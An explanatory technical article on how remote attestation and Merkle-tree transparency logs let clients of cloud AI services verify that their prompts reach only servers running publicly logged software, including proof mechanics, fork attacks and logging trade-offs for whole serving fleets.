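# Transparency logs and attestation across AI serving fleets

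## What one server's attestation proves

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which software it has loaded. A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter old ones without detection. Some cloud AI providers combine the two so that a user's phone or laptop can check a server before sending a prompt, and outsiders can examine the software that passes the check. Apple and WhatsApp run such systems. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) lists smaller providers that advertise protected hardware, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, and notes that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing "private inference".

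Such checks are in demand because a language model has to read a prompt to answer it, whereas a messaging service can carry text it cannot read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives this as the reason end-to-end encryption is not an option for large models in the cloud. Whoever controls the server's software therefore controls whether the server just answers the prompt and deletes it, or also writes a copy to a file.

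### The serving fleet

A *serving fleet* is all the servers that answer requests for one AI service. A *node* is one server in the fleet, or one protected virtual machine where a physical server hosts several. A program called a load balancer passes each request to a node with room for it. WhatsApp's load balancer chooses by region, cluster and current load, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025). The user sees a single address, but two requests sent a minute apart may go to different nodes.

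Those machines can differ in hardware. Anthropic serves its model Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and InfoQ (2025) reported the company's account of three bugs in that fleet. One was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

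The software also changes often. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues) notes that weekly updates are common in cloud services and that security patches are often rushed out. Meta updates its fleet by starting new virtual machines with the new software, directing new traffic to them and then shutting down the old ones. Both versions are live for a while, so a fleet may run more than one version even when its operator is honest.

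Testing a service's answers gives only limited evidence of what handled a request. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) offers a test for people who buy access to a model through a reseller. It compares text from the suspect service with text from a trusted one, using five probes and 250 requests. The result is statistical, and a changed configuration can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a study of the same problem, text alone cannot prove which component of a service changed. Nor can a test of the answers reveal a privacy breach in which the server responds normally but also forwards the conversation to a third party. Its text can be identical to an honest server's, so the evidence has to come from the machine.

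### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

Attestation relies mainly on two cryptographic tools. A *cryptographic hash* is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file of any size. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates can form a chain, in which the public key in each certificate verifies the signature on the next.

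A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Intel's SGX isolates a single process, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine. Large models run on GPUs, and NVIDIA sells GPUs with a comparable mode. However, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues count advanced physical attacks among the things that TEEs do not reliably withstand.

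Isolation alone does not show which program is inside, so the hardware computes a *measurement*, a cryptographic hash of the software that the node has loaded. An *attestation* is a statement of that measurement, signed with a key held in the hardware. The party that receives it compares the measurement with a *reference value*, a measurement it has already decided to accept. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of the field, calls the party that makes the comparison the verifier and the party that supplies the reference values the reference value provider. In the systems discussed here, the verifier is usually the client, the app on the user's own device.

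### One attested connection

WhatsApp's nodes, which use AMD's SEV-SNP, follow a typical sequence. When a node boots, a security processor on AMD's chip hashes the starting contents of the virtual machine: the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the kernel's command line and a small start-up filesystem. The result is the measurement, *m*. The processor doesn't hash the main filesystem directly, but the start-up filesystem contains the main filesystem's hash and checks it before continuing. If someone alters the main filesystem, the check fails unless they also replace the hash, which changes *m*. Birkholz and colleagues describe the general pattern as a cascade, in which each layer measures the next before starting it.

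Later a client asks to connect. It sends a *nonce*, *n*, a random number that it will use only once. Software inside the TEE generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one there; call the public one *K*. It then asks the security processor for a signed report. The report has a field for data of the software's choosing, which here ties the report to *K* and *n*. In essentials, the node returns

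report = (*m*, *v*, H(*K*, *n*)), together with a signature on the report by the chip's own key,

where *v* stands for the versions of the chip's firmware and H for the hash function. The client now makes its checks, and it has not yet sent any of the user's data.

1. The chip's key signed the report, and a chain of AMD certificates leads from that key to AMD's root key, of which the client carries a copy. A software imitation of a TEE fails here, because it has no such key.
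2. The firmware is recent enough. Old versions have known holes.
3. The report contains the client's own nonce.
4. The report contains the same public key that the other end of the encrypted connection is using.
5. The measurement *m* equals a reference value.

The client sends the prompt only if every check succeeds, and it uses a connection that only the holder of the private key can decrypt.

The nonce stops an attacker from reusing an old report. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a pre-launch version of the system whose reports contained no value from the client. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere in the world, and replayed the report to every client that connected. Meta added the nonce to prevent this. The public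 key prevents a different attack, in which the operator fetches a genuine report from a genuine node and presents it from an ordinary server that reads everything. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) gives the usual name for the combination, remote-attestation TLS, after the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic.

However, Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows only that the signing came after the nonce, and that the signed values may be much older. The hardware computed *m* at boot, perhaps days earlier, and *m* does not change if an attacker later breaks into the running program through a bug. It also misses any data that the node loads without measuring. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's nodes read some configuration settings after the measurement, and that an insider at Meta could have used one of them to load malicious code while the attestation stayed valid. Meta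 has since restricted those settings.

The attestation therefore proves to the client only that a genuine chip, with firmware no older than a set version, started a protected virtual machine from software with hash *m*, and that this machine holds the private key for the connection.

### What the hash leaves open

A hash identifies software but doesn't show what it does. If the code is secret, the verifier can confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE" (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*). The program might contain a back door, so the user has to rely entirely on whoever supplied the reference value.

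Open code helps if someone can read the source, compile it and get the same hash. That requires a *reproducible build*, one that gives an identical file, bit for bit, whoever runs it. Such builds are rare. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 applications that run in TEEs. For 88 of them, the developers had not published both the source code and a measurement or finished program to compare a build with. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and matched the measurements of ten, three of those only with information that the developers had not made public. That leaves about 91% of the 115 without a matching build. The obstacles are often as mundane as a timestamp that the compiler writes into the file.

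Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the source code is secure. The encrypted messenger Signal finds a user's contacts with a service inside an SGX enclave. Its *Technology preview* describes clients that use attestation to confirm that the enclave runs the published open-source code. CyberInsider reported that researchers found two critical flaws in that code, since repaired, that could have let a malicious server operator extract the enclave's private key.

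Imamura proposes linking the measurement hash to test results for the secret source code. An auditing program runs in its own TEE, tests the source, and issues an attestation that binds the results to the source's hash. A second attested program builds the software and binds the source's hash to the measurement. A client can then follow the links from the measurement to the results without anyone disclosing the code. The scheme would help with closed software, but Imamura acknowledges that the developer can run many audits and show only the favorable ones. The results also depend on the quality of the testing tools.

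The attestation also covers only one node and one connection. Even if Alice's client has checked its node, and Alice has read the source code and rebuilt it, she knows nothing about the node that serves Bob. Nor does she know anything about the node that will take her next request until her client has checked it. In a fleet of thousands of nodes, the useful question is whether all clients apply the same standard, which depends on where their reference values come from.

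### Who supplies the reference values

The simplest source of reference values is the client. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which presents a system that processes data from many users' devices inside TEEs, notes that these values are usually hardcoded in the client. In *confidential processing*, for example, jer and extro (2026) describe a journal app that can send work to a model in the cloud. Its developers compile the accepted values into the app's open-source release, so they cannot change what the app accepts "without visibly shipping everyone a new release". This protects users because, as long as they all install the same release, their apps check the nodes against the same values, which anyone can inspect.

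Built-in values suit a service that seldom changes, but they cause problems when updates are frequent. If the operator changes the node software every week, it must also issue a new client every week, and users must install it before the old nodes disappear. A client one release behind refuses the new nodes. This is worse after an urgent security patch, because the outdated client rejects the repaired software and still accepts the vulnerable version. The operator can keep old nodes running for slow updaters, but those are the nodes it most wants to retire.

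Alternatively, the client can carry the operator's public signing key instead of a list of hashes. The operator signs the hash of each new software image, and every node presents the signed hash with its attestation. The operator can then update the software without changing the client. But the signature proves only that the operator approved the image, not that other users are served by the same image.

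Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe the resulting attack using the example of an AI chat service that handles questions about health and money. Suppose the operator wants to read Alice's conversations, or a local authority compels it to. The operator builds a variant of the current software that secretly copies each conversation to a third party, signs the variant's hash, runs it on a single node, and directs Alice's requests there. Alice's client finds a genuine hardware signature, the right nonce, the right key, and a measurement that the operator has approved, so every check succeeds, and the answers look normal. Bob's client connects to an ordinary node and never encounters the variant's hash. If Alice did notice an unfamiliar hash, the operator could present it as a security update. Apple and Meta both try to hide the user's identity from the load balancer, which makes it harder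 to steer Alice to the bad node but does not stop the operator from approving a bad image.

The remaining option is to take reference values from a public record. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose a log of all code deployed for such services, and a client that refuses any node whose software lacks proof of an entry. The client carries the log's public key, so a new image requires a log entry but not a new client. Apple's devices apply a similar rule, and WhatsApp's clients check measurements against a record kept by the internet company Cloudflare. The operator in the example can still build and sign its special image, but Alice's client will accept it only if its hash is in the record. An auditor may find it there, with the operator's signature as evidence of who approved it.

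This is weaker than preventing the attack, because auditors may look only after deployment, when Alice's conversations may already have been exposed. Auditing after deployment lets an urgent patch go out without waiting for a review. The approach assumes that an operator with a reputation to lose will not carry out an attack that leaves permanent evidence. That assumption is reasonable only if the auditor reads the same record that Alice's client relied on and the operator cannot have the entry deleted later.

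## How an append-only log proves its contents and history

Transparency logs began with website certificates. A browser accepts a certificate for a site if any authority on its list signed it, so a single careless or hacked authority can vouch for an impostor. Like Alice's client, the browser can tell that the signature is genuine but not whether the signer should have made it. Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013, addresses this by putting certificates into public logs, where domain owners can look for any they never requested. Its original specification is RFC 6962. The later version, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162) by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of binary data. According to Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, people now also use such logs for software and AI models.

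A log may hold millions of entries, too many for a phone to download each time it opens a connection. The phone needs an efficient way to check that a particular entry is in the log, and that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) showed how to do both with a tree of hashes. Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree.

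### The tree and the checkpoint

The structure is a *Merkle tree*, a binary tree in which every hash above the bottom row depends on the two hashes below it. Each log entry has a leaf hash in the bottom row. Neighboring hashes combine in pairs, row by row, until a single hash remains at the top, the *root hash*. Laurie and colleagues define the two kinds of hash as

leaf hash of an entry *e* = H(0x00 ‖ *e*)

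interior hash = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining strings of bytes end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. With the usual function, SHA-256, every hash is 32 bytes long. If someone alters an entry, its leaf hash changes, and so does every hash on the path from there to the root.

The prefixes distinguish entries from interior hashes. Without them, a log's operator could add a 64-byte entry that looked like random data but was really the hashes of two hidden entries joined together. The leaf hash of that entry would equal the interior hash of the two hidden leaves. By adding one more step to a proof, the operator could then persuade a careless client that one of the hidden entries was in the log, while anyone reading the log would find only 64 meaningless bytes. With the prefixes, the two hashes have different inputs, so they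 no longer match. Laurie and colleagues call this protection second-preimage resistance, which means that nobody can find a different input that produces a given hash.

The tree can hold any number of entries. If there are *n*, the left side takes the largest power of two smaller than *n* and the right side takes the rest, so seven entries split into four and three. Each side is then split the same way. New entries go on the right, so once a block of two, four or eight entries on the left is full, its hash never changes.

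The operator signs the root hash together with the number of entries. This signed statement is called a *checkpoint*, or a signed tree head in older texts. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* specifies a plain format for it, with one line each for the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash, followed by a signature. The sample in the specification describes a log of 20,852,163 entries in only about 200 bytes.

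### Proving that an entry is present

Take a log with eight entries, *e*1 to *e*8, each of which records the hash of one approved software image. Call the leaf hashes *h*1 to *h*8, and name each interior hash after the leaves beneath it:

```
                  R8
            /            \
        h1234            h5678
        /   \            /   \
     h12     h34      h56     h78
     / \     / \      / \     / \
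    h1 h2   h3 h4    h5 h6   h7 h8
```

Alice's client holds a checkpoint for this log with size 8 and root *R*8. It is connecting to a node that runs the third image, and it needs to check whether *e*3 is in the log. An *inclusion proof* for *e*3 consists of the three hashes *h*4, *h*12 and *h*5678. The client works upward from the entry.

1. It hashes the entry itself: *h*3 = H(0x00 ‖ *e*3).
2. It combines the result with the first hash in the proof: *h*34 = H(0x01 ‖ *h*3 ‖ *h*4).
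3. It adds the second, this time on the left: *h*1234 = H(0x01 ‖ *h*12 ‖ *h*34).
4. It adds the third: H(0x01 ‖ *h*1234 ‖ *h*5678).

If the last result equals *R*8, the entry is in the log. The client knows which side each hash goes on because it knows the entry's position and the size of the log. It has not seen any of the other seven entries. To pass off an unlogged image as the third entry, the operator would have to find hashes that lead from a different starting point to the same root, which would require two different inputs with the same hash.

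Only the checkpoint needs a signature. Crosby and Wallach point out that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who delivers it. The node can therefore send its own inclusion proof with its attestation. This is also better for privacy, because a client that asks the log directly reveals which server it has been talking to. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues recommend that web servers supply the proofs themselves.

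Each extra hash in the proof doubles the size of the log it can cover, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. That is three hashes for eight entries, 20 (640 bytes) for a million, and 30 (960 bytes) for a billion. The client's work grows at the same rate, because the client computes one hash for the entry and one for each hash in the proof.

The tree is much less helpful for showing that something is absent. An auditor has to read the whole log to be sure that it contains no unexpected image. Google, which develops the log software Trillian, calls a check that requires the whole dataset a "full audit" and expects a few dedicated auditors to do it, not every client.

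Proofs also protect a program only if it checks them. A mailing-list post about certificate logs, *The names tiles Static CT API extension*, describes a review of two new log-reading programs, neither of which verified the signature on the root or checked that the entries were included under it. The programs were probably meant only to collect domain names, so skipping these checks may do little harm. A client that uses a log to decide where to send private data needs to make both checks.

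### Proving that the old entries are unchanged

An inclusion proof covers one version of the log. The operator might add a bad image on Monday, use it, and publish a log without it on Tuesday. A reader can catch this by keeping Monday's checkpoint and asking for a *consistency proof*, a short list of hashes showing that the later log begins with the exact entries of the earlier one.

Suppose that the reader saved a checkpoint when the log had four entries. The root at that time, *R*4, covered *e*1 to *e*4, so it is the hash that the larger tree calls *h*1234. The proof that the eight-entry log extends the four-entry one is the single hash *h*5678. The reader computes

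H(0x01 ‖ *R*4 ‖ *h*5678)

and compares it with *R*8. If they match, the first four entries are the same in both logs and in the same order. Had the operator removed or edited *e*2 in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and no value in place of *h*5678 would make the calculation come out right.

This case is unusually simple because four is a power of two, so the old tree appears whole within the new one. If the reader's checkpoint dates from when the log had three entries, the old root is H(0x01 ‖ *h*12 ‖ *h*3), which does not appear in the eight-entry tree. The proof then takes four hashes: *h*3, *h*4, *h*12 and *h*5678. The reader first combines *h*12 and *h*3 to reproduce the old root, then uses all four hashes to compute the new root, as in the inclusion proof. Since *h*12 and *h*3 go into both calculations, the three old entries must be the same in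 both trees. Laurie and colleagues put the maximum length at one hash more than for an inclusion proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach explain why a log needs this second kind of proof. Earlier work on authenticated data mostly assumed an honest author whose data sat on untrusted storage, so checking each signed version by itself was enough. In a tamper-evident log, the author may be dishonest and can correctly sign a well-formed version that contradicts the one before. Readers can detect the contradiction only if they have kept a checkpoint from an earlier version. A client that discards its checkpoints can confirm that an entry is in the log today, but cannot tell that another entry has disappeared since last week.

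A consistency proof does not reveal what the new entries contain. In the example, *h*5678 might cover four entries that the operator refuses to publish. Laurie and colleagues therefore tell monitors, the parties that read the whole log, to download every new entry and rebuild the root from them. If entries stay unavailable for long, the monitor should treat that as misconduct by the operator.

### Lists, chains and blockchains

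Simpler structures can also make tampering evident, such as a published list of approved images that the operator signs as a whole. Anyone can check the list, but only by downloading all of it, and signing a new list does not commit the operator to the contents of the previous one. The download hardly matters for a service with thirty releases, because the entire list is smaller than a photograph. The tree is worthwhile when the log is large or when many operators share one.

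In a *hash chain*, each link is the hash of the previous link together with the new entry, so the latest link depends on the whole history. A reader who has kept an old link can compute the chain forward through the entries added since then and check that the result matches the latest link. This takes little work for someone who checks every day. Proving that an old entry is present is harder, because the reader must follow every link from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach estimate that for a log of 80 million events, a chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event is present, compared with 3 KB for their prototype tree.

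A *blockchain* also links its records with hashes, and some blockchains, including Bitcoin, put a Merkle tree inside each block so that clients can use short proofs. Many computers with different owners run a protocol to agree on each new block, which takes time and costs money. A transparency log instead has one operator, who can add an entry immediately without anyone else's agreement, but the log's structure doesn't prevent that operator from keeping more than one history.

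The table compares the costs for a million entries, counting one 32-byte hash for each.

| Structure | Checking that one entry is present | Checking that old entries are unchanged | Who decides the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed list | The whole list, 32 MB | The whole new list, 32 MB | One operator |
| Hash chain | Every link from the entry to the end, up to 32 MB | Everything added since the last check | One operator |
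| Merkle tree log | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | At most 21 hashes, 672 bytes | One operator |
| Blockchain | A short proof within a block, plus the chain of block headers | The headers added since the last check | Many computers, by agreement |

### A promise to log and a proof of logging

A log operator can produce an inclusion proof only after adding the entry to the tree and signing the new root. To spare certificate authorities that wait, Certificate Transparency's original design has the log return a *signed certificate timestamp* as soon as it accepts a certificate. The timestamp is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, called the *maximum merge delay*, which is conventionally 24 hours. The website presents this timestamp to browsers, and a browser that accepts it is relying on an entry that may not be in the log yet.

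A log may also answer requests with a checkpoint as old as the merge delay. Laurie and colleagues conclude that a bad certificate can therefore be in use for up to twice the delay before anyone can find it, or two days at the usual setting. If the log never adds the certificate, the signed promise is evidence against the log, but somebody has to ask for the proof of inclusion after the deadline. Google's browser team does this routinely. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a monitor that checks in near real time that certificates have reached the logs and that the trees are consistent.

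Logs also break the promise by accident. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) says that important logs have missed the deadline several times. Browsers can stop trusting a log that misses it, which causes trouble for everyone who depends on that log. The newer logs run by Let's Encrypt, the certificate authority where Aas works, therefore add each submission to the tree before returning the timestamp. This takes slightly longer. The timestamp also states the entry's position, so a client can look it up directly.

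Even an entry's assigned position in the log may be only a promise to publish it. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, points out that a log could assign the position first and publish the entry later. Chrome accepts static-ct-api logs only if their merge delay is one minute or less.

A two-day gap would be serious for an AI service. If Alice's client accepted promises, the operator could run its special image and read her conversations for up to two days before an auditor could see the entry. An AI operator also needs promises less than a certificate authority does. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, and its customers are waiting for them. An AI operator that updates its software every week can wait for the log to publish the new entry, then start the new nodes once they have an inclusion proof to present. Certificates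 may also move away from promises. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a certificate with public logging built in.

### Serving the log as static files

In the original design, a reader asks the log's server for a proof, and the server finds and sends the necessary hashes. Each entry has a different proof, so caching responses helps little. According to Aas, logs at the scale of the web used databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each, readers who tried to download everything overloaded them, and the annual cloud bill approached seven figures. When operators limited download rates to cope, monitors took longer to read the log and so discovered bad certificates later.

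Newer logs publish the tree as a set of files called *tiles*, and readers assemble the proofs from them. In C2SP's *The Static Certificate Transparency API*, a full tile contains 256 consecutive hashes from one row of the tree and is exactly 8,192 bytes long. The lowest tiles contain leaf hashes. A reader can use a full tile of these to compute the eight rows above it, ending in a single hash. The log only needs to store that last hash, which goes in a tile at the second level. Each full second-level tile contributes one hash to the third level in the same way. A log of 70,000 entries has 273 full tiles of leaf hashes and a partial tile with the remaining 112. The second level has one full tile and a partial tile of 17 hashes, and the third has a partial tile with one hash.

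To prove that an entry is in a log of 2²⁰ entries, about a million, the reader fetches one tile from each of three levels. The first tile supplies eight of the 20 hashes in the proof, the second another eight, and the third the last four. The tiles total about 17 KB, compared with 640 bytes for a finished proof, so the reader downloads more and does more work. But because a full tile never changes, any web cache can store and serve it, and the log no longer needs a server that computes anything for readers. Only the checkpoint has to be fresh. Tiles also improve privacy, because a request reveals only which group of 256 entries the reader is interested in.

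The change affects storage and delivery. As Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* explains, the hashing and proofs stay the same, and a node can still fetch the tiles once, build its inclusion proof and send the short proof to clients. Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its old logs at the end of November 2025 under the plan Aas describes, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only static logs. Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, a redesigned public log of software signatures, also uses tiles.

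### Two histories with valid proofs

Both kinds of proof end in a comparison with a root hash, which the client gets from a checkpoint. The result of either proof therefore depends on which checkpoint the client has.

Suppose the operator of Alice's AI service also runs the log, and keeps two trees that share their first four entries. The operator shows Alice a tree whose fifth entry is the image that copies her conversations, and shows everyone else a tree whose fifth entry is an ordinary security patch. The operator signs a checkpoint for each tree. Alice's client receives a valid inclusion proof for the bad image and a valid consistency proof from the four-entry checkpoint it had saved. Bob's client receives valid proofs for the patch. An auditor who downloads the public tree and rebuilds the root gets the value in their own checkpoint and finds no bad image.

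Valsorda, who proposed the static design for certificate logs, also requires a transparency log to be "globally consistent". A consistency proof shows that one reader's log is append-only, but it can't show that all readers have the same log. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that users have to treat a log as a trusted third party until some further mechanism makes that unnecessary, because the log can present different views to different clients. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* forbids an operator from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. The operator in the example has done this. The two signatures together would prove it, but Alice has one of the checkpoints and the auditor has the other.

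## From many attestations to one claim about the fleet

Suppose for now that the operator keeps only one log, so Alice's client, Bob's client and the auditor all read the same entries. Each client checks only the node it is about to use, and nobody has inspected every node, but the log still supports a conclusion about all the nodes that handled anyone's prompts.

### The argument

Let *L* be the set of measurements that the operator has signed and logged for the service. The signature matters because some public logs accept entries from anyone, including attackers. Now suppose that

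every client releases data only to a node whose attested measurement is in *L*.

It follows that

every node that received data from those clients attested to software in *L*.

If a node received data after attesting to a measurement outside *L*, some client must have broken the rule by releasing that data. So if every client follows the rule, no node receives data after attesting to a measurement outside *L*. This is the *fleet-wide claim*, and it holds however many nodes there are and however the operator distributes requests among them. If *L* contains 52 images, an auditor has 52 programs to examine, whether the fleet has ten nodes or ten thousand.

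*Papaya* (2021), which describes a system for training a model on data that stays on users' phones, contains an early version of the argument. The phones proceed only if the server's program is in the log, so no program they deal with can escape an audit "without getting caught".

Clients check measurements at different times, against different versions of the log. Because the log only grows, a measurement in Monday's log is still there on Friday, so an auditor who reads Friday's log sees the measurement for every session accepted up to then.

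The rule covers only the nodes that a client sends data to directly. WhatsApp's client connects to a node called the orchestrator, which passes the request on to other nodes that run the models. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the orchestrator checks those nodes' attestations much as the client checked the orchestrator's. The orchestrator has attested to running logged software. If that software forwards data only to nodes that also attest to logged software, the claim extends to the model nodes. The client can't check this step because it depends on what the orchestrator's code does, so the client relies on whoever audits that code.

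Logged software may also send data out of the fleet on purpose. When WhatsApp's AI needs a web search, a model writes a query of up to 100 characters from the user's prompt. The node sends this query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which do not attest to anything, and they pass it to a search provider. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, before each such disclosure, a node should record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the affected user can inspect. On a benchmark for AI agents, this recording added about 0.5% to the time per task.

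The fleet-wide claim covers only accepted sessions, not every machine the operator owns. The operator could own another 500 servers that run unlogged software, and the claim would still be true as long as no client sent them anything. *L* may also include images that never ran. Neither gap does much harm to users' privacy, since a server that receives no data can't leak any. But a regulator who wanted to know what every machine in a data center was doing would learn little from the claim.

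### What the argument depends on

Taken literally, the claim depends only on the rule about clients. A client that skips the check or ignores a failed one may send data to any server, and the log won't show it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a client-side program that enforces the rule for people who use language models through a third-party router. The program accepts a measurement only after verifying the inclusion proof, the signed checkpoint, and a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it saw. In tests, it rejected an unlogged build, a build that did not match its log entry, and a log that had forked or gone backward.

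Users still have to trust that their own client behaves this way, and the operator often writes the client as well, as Meta does for WhatsApp. Outsiders can partly check its behavior by running the client on a device they control. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, clients log the attestation evidence they receive, so anyone who instruments a device can see it.

Whether the claim protects anyone depends on five more premises, one of which is that the hardware reports truthfully. Someone who can forge a chip's attestation can fill in a measurement from *L* while the node runs other software. The claim is still literally true, because the node did attest to logged software, and an auditor will find nothing wrong in the log. Such forgery is practical for an attacker with physical access. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers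 showed in October 2025 that they could forge an Intel TDX report in about 15 minutes. The forged report verified at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense. Intel considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple tries to limit the damage for its service on Google's servers by requiring two independent vendors to vouch for the components that could leak user data.

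The attestation must also include the session key, so that an ordinary server cannot present a genuine node's report as its own. When the node creates the key also matters. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a design for confidential safety tests of AI models, the node generates a key pair at boot and puts the public key in its report. WhatsApp's nodes generate a new pair for every connection. A thief who steals a private key made at boot can pass each new client's nonce to the real node, get back a fresh report that contains the matching public key, and impersonate the node until it reboots. A key made for one connection is of little use to a thief, because it matches only a report that contains the original client's nonce.

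The claim covers only what is measured, so the measurement has to include everything that affects what happens to the data. A single hash of the starting software isn't enough, because an AI node typically loads other parts after it boots, including the model. WhatsApp's nodes present separate proofs of logging for these later parts. The client also relies on the measured software to check the GPU. The virtual machine compares the GPU's own attestation with values published by NVIDIA and shuts down if they differ. If a client checks each part separately, it accepts any combination of logged parts, so three operating systems and four applications make twelve possible nodes, of which auditors may have tested only a few.

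Everyone must see the same *L*, because an operator that shows Alice and the auditor different histories can keep an image out of the audit. Running the log inside a TEE does not prevent this by itself because, as Shiina and colleagues point out, an operator can run two copies of the correct log software with different contents, and both will pass attestation.

Finally, someone has to examine the entries. If nobody does, a malicious image can stay in *L* indefinitely, and every client will accept it. Audits are expensive, so Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect only a few organizations to perform them, but all users benefit because they share the log. The log service can also make some checks itself before it accepts an entry, such as whether the build used authorized versions of its libraries. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect most breaches to come from a bug or hidden back door in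 the software inside the TEE, not from forged hardware reports. When the software is at fault, the attested measurement is still correct, so an investigator can trace the breach to a log entry and to whoever signed it.

### Releases, machines or attestations

So far *L* has contained software releases, but an operator could also log each machine or each attestation. For example, an operator might run a fleet of 10,000 nodes, release new software once a week, and reboot every node once a day.

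| One entry for each | Entries in a year | Longest inclusion proof | What a reader learns | What it discloses about operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 52 | 6 hashes, 192 bytes | Which programs may have received data | Timing of updates |
| Machine | 10,000, plus replacements | 14 hashes, 448 bytes | Which machines may belong to the fleet | Size and growth of the fleet |
| Attestation, one per boot | 3.65 million | 22 hashes, 704 bytes | Which program each listed machine started, and when | Outages, speed of updates, machines still on old software |

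A log could handle even the largest of these numbers. The prototype log service that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues built registers 1,550 entries a second, so it could register the year's 3.65 million attestations in about 39 minutes. The volume would be much greater for a service like WhatsApp's, whose nodes produce a new attestation for every connection. If each of the 10,000 nodes accepted one connection a minute, they would produce 14.4 million attestations a day, or about 5.3 billion a year. The prototype would need about two and a half hours to register each day's entries. An auditor who has to download everything would face a heavier burden. At one kilobyte per entry, a year of releases takes up 52 KB, a year of boots 3.65 GB, and a year of connections 5.3 TB.

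The release log is small because many nodes run the same software, so each entry covers about 70,000 boots. If the operator built a serial number into every node's image, each node would have a different measurement, and the weekly releases would need 520,000 entries a year instead of 52.

A release log makes this saving without combining attestations. Each client checks the ones it receives, and perhaps nobody ever sees the rest. *Signature aggregation*, by contrast, is a cryptographic method that combines many signatures into one short value. A verifier who checks that value learns that every signer signed, so aggregating 10,000 attestations would show that all 10,000 nodes had reported.

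A log of machines helps mainly with the premise about hardware, because a client can refuse a report from a chip that is not in the log. The log does not record what the machines run. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet to defend against supply-chain tampering, but its announcement does not specify who can read the ledger.

Only a log of attestations links a machine to a program and a time, so no other log comes close to a full count of what ran where. The operator could still leave out some boots unless clients require proof that the log contains the attestation they were shown. Even then, a node that no client contacts could be missing from the log.

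An auditor with both a machine log and an attestation log could list the machines that did not report on a given day, but could not tell whether a machine on that list was switched off or running something else. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018) describes a similar check in its design for handling complaints inside an enclave. The enclave signs a routine message at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and its administrators watch for missing messages and unexpected restarts.

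Operators have reasons to keep the more detailed logs private. When Apple extended its service to Google's data centers, InfoQ (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed how much capacity was involved or in which regions. A public list of machines would reveal at least the scale. A public log of attestations would also show attackers which machines had not yet received a security patch, and if it had one entry per connection, it would show the traffic at every node.

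Operators can disclose less. *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'* describes a public registry that lets anyone with a processor's identifier check whether the processor belongs to Google, without publishing a list of Google's machines. In the system by Shiina and colleagues, each user can retrieve all the records about their own data but nobody else's. Users can individually hold the operator to account with a restricted log like this, but outsiders can't use it to count anything.

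### Systems that log individual attestations

Most existing examples run on blockchains, which already provide a public ledger. Flashbots' *Flashtestations* describes one for *block builders*, the programs that choose and order the transactions in each new block. Users want evidence that a builder followed the announced ordering rules. The builder runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine, generates a key there, and submits its attestation to a program on the blockchain, which verifies the attestation and records the key. The builder can then sign a hash of each block's contents with the key. The system keeps a log of all attestation events.

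On Unichain, every block is public, so anyone can count the blocks that lack a proof. After the announcement *The First L2 TEE Block Builder is Live on Unichain Mainnet*, a reader asked for an audit trail showing which blocks came from the TEE and which from a fallback. An AI service has no public list of its requests, so even with a complete set of attestations, outsiders could not confirm the total number of requests.

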